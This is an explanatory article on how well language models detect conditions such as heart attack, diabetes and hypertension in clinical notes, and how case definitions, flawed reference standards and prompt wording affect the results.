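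Among patients assessed for a possible heart attack, about 1 in 3 over 75 has a raised troponin, compared with 1 in 20 under 50. Older patients are therefore exposed to both kinds of error. A model will miss some of their heart attacks if its prompt requires chest pain, and will diagnose heart attacks they never had if the prompt accepts any raised troponin.

Mills and colleagues require the troponin to rise or fall between measurements, with at least one result above the limit for the patient's sex. They also require other evidence, such as symptoms, new changes on the electrocardiogram, or a scan that shows a blocked artery or newly damaged heart muscle. The invented admission note gives only one troponin value, so a strict reader would want a second.

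Using the same troponin limit for men and women can cause errors. For the newest version of one common troponin test, the limit for women is half the limit for men. A prompt that applied the men's limit to everyone would miss heart damage in women whose results fell between the two limits.

In the next invented note, the wording is clear and the right answer still depends on the case definition.

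> 70F, urosepsis, BP 82/50, HR 130. Troponin 40, then 95 ng/L. New ST depression, resolved w/ fluids. Echo: no new WMA. Coronary CT: no stenosis.

A severe infection has lowered this woman's blood pressure and made her heart race. Her troponin is rising, and her electrocardiogram temporarily showed that the heart muscle was short of oxygen. The scans showed no narrowed coronary artery and no new weakness in the heart wall's movement ("WMA" means wall motion abnormality).

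Under the previous universal definition, from 2018, she could count as having a "type 2" heart attack, in which another illness deprives the heart of oxygen. That category included patients with healthy coronary arteries. The new definition, published in August 2026, renames this a secondary heart attack and requires imaging that shows a badly narrowed artery or new damage to the heart muscle to confirm it. She has neither, so she no longer counts as having had a heart attack of this type.

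A model asked "Did this patient have an acute myocardial infarction?" isn't told which definition to use. If it was trained mainly on text written before August 2026, it will probably use the older one. A hospital's heart attack count may also fall after it adopts the new definition, even though its patients are no healthier.

The new definition also changes the meaning of "MINOCA" from myocardial *infarction* with non-obstructive coronary arteries to myocardial *injury* with non-obstructive coronary arteries. Doctors use the term while they are still looking for the cause, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows a heart attack in only 22–27% of these patients. A model that uses the old meaning will usually report a heart attack that the patient did not have. Models in the Alberta study made a similar error when they read "acute coronary syndrome" as a heart attack, because the term also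 covers angina without one.

Diseases that doctors define by a numerical threshold raise the same problem. The Ontario study counted a hemoglobin A1c of 6.5% as diabetes, so a patient with 6.4% and no other evidence was negative, even though a repeat test could easily differ by 0.1 percentage points. A patient whose blood pressure stays around 135/85 has hypertension under American guidelines, which diagnose it from 130/80, but not under European guidelines, which diagnose it from 140/90. The researcher has to choose the threshold, decide how many readings must reach it, and put both in the prompt.

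### A Spanish study of heart failure

In *Multicriteria Optimization of Language Models for Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, Mata, Pachón and colleagues (2025) found that written rules also left gaps at a hospital in Huelva. In heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat, but fluid still builds up in the body. The researchers wanted to find it because it can be a sign of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease that doctors often overlook, in which protein deposits damage the heart.

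Two specialists in medical documentation independently labelled 15,304 documents from 262 patients. They followed a guideline, prepared with a cardiologist, that listed expressions indicating the presence or absence of the condition. "Diastolic heart failure" and "acute pulmonary edema" counted as positive. A mention of heart failure counted as negative if the document did not say whether the pumping function was preserved.

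The researchers then trained eight small language models on the labelled documents. These models only sort text into categories and do not follow a written prompt. On 3,032 documents from new patients, the best model under each of three training strategies missed between 8 and 12 of the 275 positives.

All three models missed one document that had a positive human label. It described a fast, irregular heartbeat, a high blood level of a protein that the heart releases under strain, and a chest X-ray with an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs. Mata and colleagues checked the guideline and found that it did not list these findings as sufficient on their own. They judged the human reasoning valid but broader than the written criteria, which the models had followed.

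Whether this was a false negative depends on the case definition. The label was wrong if a positive document must contain a listed expression, but the models were wrong if the document need only give a cardiologist good reason to suspect the condition. Neither definition is fully satisfactory. An X-ray can show fluid in the lungs but not whether the heart's pumping function is preserved, yet the guideline accepted "acute pulmonary edema", which has the same limitation.

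The two specialists often interpreted the guideline differently. They agreed that 700 documents were positive and disagreed on 694 others. The cardiologist classified 440 of those 694 as positive, so one doctor's judgment determined a large share of the positive labels the models learned from.

### How well do models handle unusual or incomplete cases?

Most of the direct evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases used for teaching or testing. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment.

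According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the available information. The models did much worse when they had to list the possible diagnoses from the early findings, with failure rates often above 80%.

The lists were probably better than that figure suggests, because an answer failed if it left out one correct disease or included one wrong one. In a statistical analysis, average accuracy was only about 21 percentage points lower for the differential diagnosis than for the final diagnosis, which suggests that many of the failed lists were nearly right. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores. However, the vignettes are public, so the answers may have been in some models'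 training data.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. For the woman with nausea and fatigue, a model might diagnose a stomach infection without checking whether her heart is the cause. A phenotyping prompt that names heart attack reduces this risk.

The study did not compare typical cases with atypical ones. Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues came closer in an earlier paper, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (2024). They gave the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT 25 Japanese vignettes of common diseases with unusual features, based on real patients whom doctors had at first misdiagnosed. Physicians graded how atypical each case was.

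ChatGPT put the right disease first in 3 of the 25 cases and among its first five suggestions in 11. The right disease was in the first five for 9 of the 15 less atypical cases but only 2 of the 10 more atypical ones. One of the less atypical patients was a 55-year-old woman with a heart attack, which ChatGPT ranked second. The groups were small and included different diseases, so the unusual features may not explain the whole difference. The model is also several generations old.

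The writer of a clinical vignette has already selected the relevant facts, and the case has a known answer. A hospital record also contains old illnesses and copied text, and it lacks results for tests that nobody ordered. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* criticises many evaluations for using simplified cases that do not unfold over time. Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* that information about real patients may be less complete and less orderly than in cases prepared by experts.

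In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified 145 patients with a rare disease in real records from a Boston hospital and extracted an average of 128 signs, symptoms and other findings for each. They then asked five open models to name each patient's ten most likely rare diseases from these findings. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included 40% of the patients' diseases in its answers.

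The models tended to miss a disease when the patient's findings matched its published description weakly, or when the match involved features that are uncommon in that disease. This is evidence that atypical cases are harder for models in real records too. But the task was much harder than answering yes or no about one named disease, and the researchers tested no leading commercial model. Neither this study nor the vignette studies measured how often a model misses a heart attack without chest pain in hospital notes.

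### Patients whom nobody diagnosed

Suppose the woman with nausea had gone to a clinic where the doctor diagnosed a stomach infection and sent her home. Her record would not mention a heart attack, so a reference standard based on recorded diagnoses would list her as not having had one. If the model also answered no, the evaluation would count her as a true negative even though the model had missed her heart attack.

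Patients whose illness does not look typical are common. MRI scans of people over 70 in the general population show signs of an unrecognised heart attack in about 1 in 5, although most of these were small. Mills and colleagues report that many such patients later remember symptoms. Some had not thought them serious, and others had sought help but were not diagnosed with a heart attack.

Missing diagnoses can also make a better model look worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients had a heart attack. Doctors diagnosed all 65 who had chest pain but only 20 of the 35 without it, so the reference standard lists 85 cases. The table compares two models that make no other errors.

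| | Model that requires chest pain | Model that finds every heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patients reported as cases | 65 | 100 |
| Measured sensitivity | 65/85 ≈ 76% | 85/85 = 100% |
| True sensitivity | 65/100 = 65% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 65/65 = 100% | 85/100 = 85% |
| True positive predictive value | 65/65 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% |

The first model appears more sensitive than it is. The second appears to produce 15 false positives, but all 15 are patients whose heart attacks the doctors missed. Revising the prompt to remove these apparent errors would make the second model worse.

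Registries have the same problem because they include only diagnosed patients, so the true share of heart attacks without chest pain is probably higher than registry figures show. Some studies also exclude people whose symptoms are hard to establish. Altstidl and colleagues excluded 62 patients with incomplete symptom records, for reasons that included resuscitation, dementia and language barriers. *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, a Danish study of emergency calls, excluded nursing home residents and calls with missing or uninformative symptoms. Even among the remaining 5,418 calls about heart attacks, chest pain was not the main recorded symptom in 24.2%.

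The hidden false negatives are thus likely to be most common among older people, women, people with diabetes, and patients who cannot easily describe their symptoms. The reference standard can miss people with rare diseases even after a correct diagnosis. According to Eiz AlDin and colleagues, more than half of the entries in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, have no directly matching ICD code, so labels based on codes may list these patients as healthy.

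Reviewers who reread the full chart can find some undiagnosed patients if it contains the evidence. If the clinic never measured the woman's troponin or recorded an electrocardiogram, her chart would list only nausea and fatigue, and neither a reviewer nor a model could tell that she had had a heart attack.

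## Can a prompt be written that covers every case?

Researchers can add an instruction to the prompt for each kind of error described so far. In a prompt about heart attacks, they could list more abbreviations and synonyms, exclude heart attacks in the patient's relatives, explain how to classify suspected cases, and note that some patients have no chest pain. Such instructions remove errors, but researchers cannot foresee every wording, and an instruction that corrects one error can cause another.

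### Three prompts in Alberta

Pan and colleagues tested fairly short prompts on a full year of hospital records. The records contained 551,095 notes on 3,088 patients admitted in 2015, an average of 178 per patient. All the patients came from a registry of people who have had a thin tube passed into the heart or its arteries, so heart disease was far more common among them than on an ordinary ward. The reference standard combined the registry's labels with diagnosis codes.

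The researchers wrote one yes-or-no prompt for each of three conditions:

- The heart attack prompt told the model to be careful with four abbreviations: "ami", "mi", "stemi" and "non-stemi".
- The diabetes prompt told it to look for raised blood glucose, a mention of the diagnosis, or diabetes drugs.
- The hypertension prompt told it to look for high readings or symptoms, a mention of the diagnosis, or blood pressure drugs.

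Three more prompts extracted troponin, glucose and blood pressure values, which a program then compared with fixed limits. These added almost nothing, probably because the notes rarely included laboratory results. The troponin prompt found 0.1% of the heart attacks on its own. The table shows the combined results.

| Condition | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
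|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 55.4% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 76.5% |
| Diabetes | 27.7% | 91.0% | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| Hypertension | 65.9% | 94.3% | 32.6% | 72.2% |

The model found most cases of all three conditions, but it also reported hypertension in two thirds of the patients who did not have it. Its positive predictive value for hypertension was 72.2%, only a little better than the 65.9% that would come from answering yes for every patient. Diagnosis codes had specificities of 87% to 98%, although that comparison favours the codes because they were part of the reference standard.

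Pan and colleagues sorted the false positives into four groups. The last column of the table is an inference from their prompts, not one of their findings.

| Group | Share | Example | Could a clearer prompt help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes state the diagnosis, but the reference standard lacks it | 25% | A discharge summary mentions a STEMI | No, since the model may be right |
| The notes strongly suggest the condition | 40–50% | Chest pain and a raised troponin | Partly, by saying how much evidence is enough |
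| The notes mention a past illness or a relative's | 15% | An old heart attack | Yes, by saying whose illness counts and when |
| Other errors | 10–20% | A blood pressure of 112/78 becomes hypertension | Probably not |

The hypertension prompt may have caused some of the errors in the second group. In it, the researchers told the model to treat blood pressure drugs as relevant, and they found false positives in patients who took ramipril. Doctors also prescribe ramipril for heart failure and after heart attacks, so many patients in a heart registry take it for those reasons. A longer list of drugs in the prompt would probably have produced more of these errors.

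The heart attack prompt didn't say whether a past heart attack counts, and that rule is harder to write than it looks. The registry's staff recorded a history of heart attack as a risk factor, yet the researchers counted some reports of past heart attacks as false positives. Researchers have to settle the question in the reference standard before they can give a model the rule.

### Cases lost before the model read the notes

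A prompt has no effect on text that the model never receives. Running one prompt on all the notes would have taken about 20 hours, so Pan and colleagues reduced the amount of text first. They ran the model on up to 200 samples of each of the 64 document types and dropped the types for which it rarely answered yes. From the remaining documents, they kept only sentences with certain keywords. For heart attack, this left 19 document types and 6.9% of the words.

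After filtering, 93.3% of the heart attack cases remained, compared with 98.5% for diabetes and 97.9% for hypertension. If the 93.3% applies to all 1,710 patients with a heart attack, the filter removed about 115 of them. The whole system missed about 200, so more than half of its false negatives may have come from the filter rather than the prompt or the model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter, which kept 4.4% of the words but only 86.2% of the cases.

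The keywords for heart attack included "mi", "ecg" and "troponin". Filtering the invented admission note with these keywords would remove the sentence about the stent, which is some of the best evidence that doctors treated the woman for a heart attack.

### Why did more detailed prompts do worse?

Pan and colleagues also tried longer prompts that included clinical guidelines, such as a troponin limit of 14 ng/L and the names of specific drugs, but the shorter prompts worked better. They suspect that too much detail overwhelmed the model or made its task ambiguous.

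The added rules may also have been poor. Since a raised troponin alone does not establish a heart attack, a model that followed the 14 ng/L rule perfectly would still produce false positives. And this model was bad at applying numerical rules, as its errors with normal blood pressure readings show. The researchers don't report scores for the longer prompts, so readers can't tell how much worse the results were or which lines were responsible.

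The researchers conclude that it is hard to write a prompt that covers the full range of presentations, medical terms and abbreviations. They add that a prompt can't make up for a model's weak reasoning or gaps in its medical knowledge, and that writing a good one takes a lot of trial and error.

The evidence for this comes from a single small model, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, released in 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose it because it ran on the health authority's own hardware and answered 8 of 10 test questions in 31 seconds. Another model answered 9 but took 552 seconds. Newer models can follow much longer instructions, so the finding that moderate prompts beat detailed ones may not apply to them. The point about the range of wordings depends less on the model, because it also concerns what a person can write down in advance.

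### The long tail of wordings

Clinicians describe most diseases in a few common ways and many rare ones. Zipf's law roughly describes such patterns in language. Under it, the second most common wording occurs half as often as the most common, the third occurs a third as often, and so on.

The following calculation is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that clinicians have 1,000 wordings for a disease and that these follow Zipf's law. If a prompt lists the *n* most common wordings, then:

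share of mentions on the list = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000)

| Wordings on the list | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 28% |
| 20 | 48% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 473 | 90% |

The first 20 wordings in the list cover almost half of all mentions, but the next 80 add only 21 percentage points. The rarest wording accounts for about 1 mention in 7,500, so a researcher who read 500 mentions while writing the prompt would have about a 6% chance of seeing it. If clinicians used 10,000 wordings instead of 1,000, a list of 100 would cover only 53% of mentions.

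A list of wordings should identify a larger share of patients than of mentions, since most records mention a disease more than once. With three independent mentions, the chance that at least one uses one of the 20 most common wordings is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. But mentions in the same record are rarely independent, because doctors copy text from earlier notes and tend to repeat their own phrases.

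### Why the list matters less for a language model

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can recognise many wordings that its prompt does not list. In Alberta, the heart attack prompt did not include "NSTEMI", the usual abbreviation for a heart attack without ST elevation, but the model still identified the diagnosis from discharge summaries that used it.

Hein, Christie and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models*. They used GPT-4o to identify types of kidney tumor in 2,297 pathology reports, which describe what a specialist saw in a tissue sample, and wrote a set of keyword rules for the same task. The table gives the F1-scores.

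| Tumor type | Reports | Keyword rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cell carcinoma | 1,716 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Papillary carcinoma | 235 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Chromophobe carcinoma | 109 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Clear cell papillary tumor | 48 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| TFEB-altered carcinoma | 10 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| TFE3-rearranged carcinoma | 8 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The keyword rules did well on common tumors with stable names but lost most of their accuracy on rare ones, whose names have changed over the years and which pathologists often report in a comment or a later addition. GPT-4o's perfect scores on the two rarest types are weak evidence because those types appeared in only 18 reports, and the researchers had also spent six rounds improving its prompts. Even so, GPT-4o kept most of its accuracy on rare tumors.

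Suppose a model recognises every wording listed in the prompt and 90% of the others. The earlier calculation then implies that it would recognise about 95% of mentions with 20 wordings listed and about 97% with 100. The 80 extra entries add 2 percentage points for this model, compared with 21 for a keyword search.

A list can cause errors if the model treats it as complete, which may be why GPT models missed "liver inflammation" in the irAE-GPT study. But a list is still useful for shorthand that only one hospital uses.

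### A prompt revised after its errors

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* shows what revising a prompt once can achieve. The task was to find patients who had lived in a long-term care facility during the year before admission, because they more often carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The prompt specified this period and the facilities that counted: assisted living, skilled nursing, nursing homes, some rehabilitation centres, and group homes that help residents with daily activities.

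With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98% on 1,017 notes from 12 hospitals in the University of Maryland's system. It missed 2 patients. One note used an informal short name for a particular facility, and the other used an abbreviation for a facility in a passage where the clinician was unsure. The model correctly interpreted some abbreviations that weren't in the prompt, such as "TCC" for a transitional care center.

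It also produced 21 false positives:

- 6 patients lived in retirement homes or independent housing for older people.
- 3 had only a recommendation for future placement.
- 3 needed help with daily activities, but their notes didn't mention a facility.
- 2 had stayed in addiction treatment or recovery homes.
- The other 7 had various causes.

Most of the errors in the first four groups came from rules that the prompt left out or only implied. It had no rule that a retirement home doesn't count, and a reasonable person could have made the same mistake. It excluded "behavioral" rehabilitation, but had no note that this covers addiction treatment.

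The researchers added these distinctions and tested the revised prompt on 1,067 intensive care patients at the Johns Hopkins Hospital. Testing it on the Maryland notes again would have overstated its performance, because they had written the new rules to fit those notes.

| At Johns Hopkins | First prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 94% |
| Specificity | 93% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 52% |

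The revision removed nearly 30 of about 70 false positives but caused the model to miss one more of the 48 positive patients, a tradeoff many researchers would accept.

The team then reread the notes where the model's answers under the revised prompt still differed from the human labels. The model was right in 35 of the 41 remaining false positives and 2 of the 3 false negatives. Only one research assistant had labelled each note at this hospital. The corrections raised the number of patients labelled as having lived in a facility from 48 to 81.

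Treating those 35 answers as mistakes and tightening the prompt further would have made the model miss real cases. Some of the positives that the revised prompt had already removed may also have been correct, but the researchers reread only the disagreements that remained.

### Writing down the unstated rules

Human reviewers also need rules like the one about retirement homes. Labelling projects usually collect these rules in written guidelines, and new reviewers practise on sample texts until they apply them as intended. A language model doesn't get this practice, so the researcher has to write everything into the prompt.

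The prompts in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, a study of emergency department reports, contain many rules of this kind. The nausea prompt includes the line "Vomiting is not the same as nausea" and a request for the patient's last recorded status. Under a rule in another prompt, the model must ignore an improvement that followed pain medication. A doctor might apply either rule without thinking, or apply a different one.

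In a 2025 study of disease names in research abstracts, Kim and colleagues tested whether existing guidelines could serve as prompts. GPT-4o had an F1-score of 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the full guidelines added. The score rose to 0.50 when the model revised the guidelines after comparing its answers with the correct ones, and to 0.58 when a human expert made the revisions.

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test with newer models and three collections of abstracts. The table shows F1-scores for the collection used in the 2025 study.

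| Model | Short prompt | With guidelines | With revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The guidelines helped every model, and the revisions added only 0.01 to 0.03. In the other two collections, the guidelines also raised scores, by 0.02 to 0.08. Kim and colleagues argue that the models scored low with short prompts mostly because nobody had told them the conventions, not because they lacked medical knowledge. For example, the guidelines counted "tumor" as a disease name because a standard medical vocabulary does, while GPT-4o often left it out.

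These gains probably overstate how much guidelines would help with disease detection. A model scored a point only if it marked exactly the right words and put them in the right one of four categories, and a researcher who only wants to know whether a patient has a disease needs neither. The 2025 study also scored GPT-4o more leniently, counting any overlap with the right words and ignoring the category. On that measure, the guidelines raised the F1-score only from 0.74 to 0.78. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.94, while recall fell from 0.70 to 0.66. With the guidelines, the model made fewer false identifications but missed some disease names that it had found without them.

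Good guidelines also take a lot of work and expertise to write. Hsu, Ugbala and colleagues, in *Synthesized annotation guidelines are knowledge-lite boosters for clinical information extraction*, propose synthesizing them instead of writing them by hand. Even if a machine states a rule clearly, the researcher still has to decide which cases it covers, such as whether a retirement home counts.

### How a new rule creates a new error

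An instruction that prevents errors for one disease can cause them for another. If a model keeps reporting old heart attacks as current ones, adding the line "Ignore past medical history" to the prompt would remove those false positives. In a prompt about diabetes, the same line may cause false negatives, because some patients' diabetes appears only in the list of past conditions.

Hein and colleagues told their model to focus on the current tissue sample in pathology reports and not on the patient's history. The model then ignored history that the pathologist had relied on, as when a report called a tumor "consistent with known renal cell carcinoma". The researchers call this "malicious compliance", although the model was only applying the instruction literally. They replaced the rule with a narrower one, which allowed the model to use an earlier diagnosis if the report linked it to the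 current sample and the diagnosis still fitted.

With the new rule, the system still missed 32 clear cell carcinomas in the 2,297 reports, 28 of them because it made too little use of the patient's history. It also wrongly reported 14 cases of cancer that had spread, 6 of them because it misread the history. Because the errors included both missed and false diagnoses, neither a stricter nor a looser rule about history would have removed them all.

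In the follow-up study of labelling guidelines, GPT-5 had been leaving out conditions that appeared in lists of a patient's features, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". After a new rule told it to label each item in such a list, these misses fell from 7 to 1 in the 10 practice abstracts. But the revised guidelines also led to a new false positive, in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation" in several organs.

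The risk of contradictory instructions grows as the prompt gets longer, because each new rule can conflict with every earlier one. A prompt with 10 rules has 45 pairs that might conflict, and one with 30 rules has 435. "Count insulin as evidence of diabetes" and "Do not make assumptions" both sound sensible, but a prompt that contains only these two rules doesn't specify which one applies to a patient on insulin. Hein and colleagues tried to limit the number of rules by writing general instructions and adding difficult cases as examples.

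The researchers came to think that the wording of the prompt mattered less than deciding clearly what to extract and why. One report described the removal of a cancerous kidney and the healthy adrenal gland above it. The model could list both organs as the site of the sample, or only the one with cancer. Each answer suits a different study. The researchers chose to list both, because another field already recorded where the cancer was. After six rounds of such decisions, the model made major errors in 14 of the 1,413 items (1%) it extracted from the 152 reports used to develop the prompts.

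### How much does the wording change the answer?

Two researchers who agree on every rule will still phrase the prompt differently. Murin (2026) tested how much the phrasing matters in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, using three prompts that asked for the same information from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. One was continuous prose, one told the model to quote its evidence before answering, and one was a questionnaire. Murin ran all three on the same 1,500 summaries with GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

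One task was to choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Changing the prompt changed the answer for about 12% of patients with GPT-5.4 and for 26% to 32% with the smaller model. Switching between the two models with the same prompt changed the answer for 46% to 48%. Many of the disagreements involved vague categories such as "other", where more than one answer was defensible. Sharply defined conditions, such as pulmonary embolism, caused less disagreement.

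The models also answered 17 questions with "yes", "no" or "not documented". These covered matters such as shock, memory problems and kidney injury. In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, the smaller model's answers to the three prompts disagreed as follows:

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| "No" with one prompt, "not documented" with another | 68.6% |
| "Yes" with one prompt, "not documented" with another | 29.4% |
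| "Yes" with one prompt, "no" with another | 1.9% |

Most of this instability would not affect a count of patients with a disease, because "no" and "not documented" both mean the patient isn't a case. When Murin merged the two answers, the typical agreement between prompts rose from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.91 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.69 to 0.81 for the smaller model. But the distinction matters to someone who wants to know whether a doctor checked for a problem and ruled it out. A researcher who doesn't need the distinction can avoid many disagreements by leaving it out of the answer format.

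The remaining differences can still change a result. The smaller model found acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 14.4% to 16.6% of the 6,500 patients, depending on the prompt. That is a difference of about 140 patients between prompts meant to ask the same question. Random variation in the model's output is unlikely to explain it, since Murin used the setting that minimises such variation. In the care home study, which used the same setting, repeating a prompt on five days gave almost identical answers.

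Murin had no human labels, so these results measure consistency rather than accuracy, and three prompts can all give the same wrong answer. But if rewording a prompt noticeably changes the number of cases detected, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and a researcher who ran only one prompt would not see the discrepancy.

### What can a prompt not fix?

Some errors remain even when the prompt states the right rule. Hein and colleagues' instructions said that a tumor growing directly into a neighbouring organ does not count as cancer that has spread. Such growth still accounted for 5 of the model's 14 false reports of spread. Five reports from outside hospitals did not make clear which of several tissue samples some of the tests belonged to. The model kept assigning the results to every similar sample, even after the researchers added a worked example of the right answer.

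The Alberta model treated Synthroid, a thyroid hormone, as evidence of diabetes. A line in the prompt could correct that error, but the researcher would have to discover it first, and then do the same for every other drug the model gets wrong. A model with more knowledge of drugs, or a program that looks them up, is a better remedy. Ordinary software is also better for blood pressure readings, because it can compare them with a threshold without error.

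No prompt can supply a fact that is missing from the note. In the Maryland hospitals, the admission field listed a care facility as the place 5 patients came from, but human reviewers found no sign of it in the patients' admission notes. A model would need that field as well as the notes to identify these patients. The field alone would not have been enough, since it identified only 25 of the 76 patients whose notes mentioned a facility.

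A researcher can often find the cause of an error by giving the same prompt and text to a clinician who has not worked on the project. If the clinician answers correctly, the model is at fault, and more rules may not help. If the clinician asks what counts as a case, the prompt is missing a rule. If the clinician asks to see the rest of the chart, the text is missing a fact. The clinician should receive exactly what the model received after any filtering, or the comparison will hide the cases that the filter removed.

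Saha and Edgcomb advise researchers to revise prompts only on notes that they won't use for the final test. Otherwise the prompt can end up with a rule for each error in the test notes, and its score will be a poor guide to how well it works on new patients. For example, the Maryland team could have added the short name of the facility that the model had missed. That would have corrected one answer in their own notes but wouldn't have helped a hospital in another state, where the care homes have different names.

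## Do larger and newer models remove the errors?

The Alberta researchers used a small model from 2023, and models that are far larger and up to three years newer are now available. In tests of many models on the same notes, the larger and newer ones produce far fewer false positives. False negatives have fallen much less, and some newer models miss more cases than the ones they replaced.

### Forty-six models on the same notes

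Mukherjee and colleagues compared 46 models on 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and 200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital. Forty-two were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The other four were GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The human readers recorded 1,666 positive labels across the 29 conditions. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from that number and each model's recall and precision.

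| Model | Recall | Precision | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 78.0% | 45.6% | 370 | 1,550 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 77.0% | 57.4% | 380 | 950 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% | 73.0% | 650 | 380 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 69.0% | 75.4% | 520 | 380 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 68.5% | 76.7% | 520 | 350 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4% | 80.9% | 690 | 230 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% | 34.6% | 270 | 2,640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 410 | 550 |
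| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 83.1% | 650 | 210 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 66.2% | 78.5% | 560 | 300 |

Small, early models answered yes far too often. Among the Qwen 1.5 models, the 72B version produced about a quarter as many false positives as the 7B version, but it missed more cases.

The researchers also estimated the effect of size across all the open models, holding model family, release date and note length constant. A model with ten times as many parameters had about 3.6 times the odds of being right when it answered yes, but only 1.06 times the odds of finding a true case. At these ratios, if a small model had 50% precision and 70% recall, a model ten times larger would have about 78% precision and 71% recall.

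Newer open models also had higher precision, but their recall was lower on average. Total errors still fell by almost half over two generations of the 7B Qwen models. They did not fall for the 72B models, where Qwen 2.5 avoided about 150 of Qwen 1.5's false positives but missed about 180 more cases. The newer 72B model seems to have required stronger evidence to answer yes, without interpreting the notes more accurately.

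The prompt may explain some of the missed cases. The researchers used the same prompt for every model, and it didn't specify whether a past illness counted. In the MedicalBench test of hard cases, GPT-5 found twice as many positives when it was instructed to consider implied conditions, so some of these models might also have found more cases with a different prompt.

The labels may explain other errors. A different reader labelled each hospital's notes, and peptic ulcer disease was positive in 47 of the 200 Boston notes but only 8 of the 180 from the NIH. The patients may have differed that much. But if the Boston reader accepted weaker evidence, a stricter model would appear to miss more cases there.

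Results also varied widely by condition. On hypertension, the average F1-score was 93% for both the Claude and GPT models, 80% for Qwen and 77% for Llama. On drug abuse, it was 77% for Claude and 76% for GPT, but 18% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Only 9 patients had a positive label for drug abuse, so the commercial models' scores are uncertain, and a few false positives can greatly reduce precision. The Qwen and Llama averages also include some very small models. Even so, a hospital that chose a model by its overall score could end up with one that performs poorly on the condition it needs to detect.

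Some of the older models often gave no usable answer. Qwen 1 14B gave none for 65% of the prompts. Its F1-score of 58.7% excludes those prompts, and counting them as errors lowers it to 5.4%. For most of the other models, counting unusable answers as errors changed the score by less than one percentage point.

Nearly all of the 46 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study shows how models improved up to then but not how well current ones perform. Age and size also leave much of the variation in performance unexplained. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. Newer models tended to score higher, but release date accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores (correlation 0.51).

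### A heart registry with six kinds of question

A registry also needs answers to harder questions than whether a patient has diabetes. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy changes as the questions become more ambiguous. They used 232 questions from an American registry of heart catheterisations, the same thin-tube procedure the Alberta patients had. Two certified abstractors, whose job is to extract registry data from charts, answered the questions for 25 patients and settled disagreements by discussion.

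The researchers first ran a pilot with three patients at another hospital. For each question about medical history, the model identified an average of 89 sources in the record that might contain the answer, but could answer from fewer than half of them. In the main test, the abstractors therefore chose which kinds of document the model received for each group of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones.

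Before anyone saw the models' answers, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories, from least to most ambiguous. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | Questions | Mean accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event | 62 | 96.1% | Did the patient go home on a particular drug? |
| Presence of a condition | 41 | 94.9% | Does the patient have diabetes? |
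| Administrative | 18 | 93.7% | What is the patient's date of birth? |
| Laboratory result or measurement | 10 | 90.1% | What was the creatinine before the procedure? |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | Why did the patient need the procedure? |
| Timing of an event | 4 | 62.0% | When did the patient arrive? |

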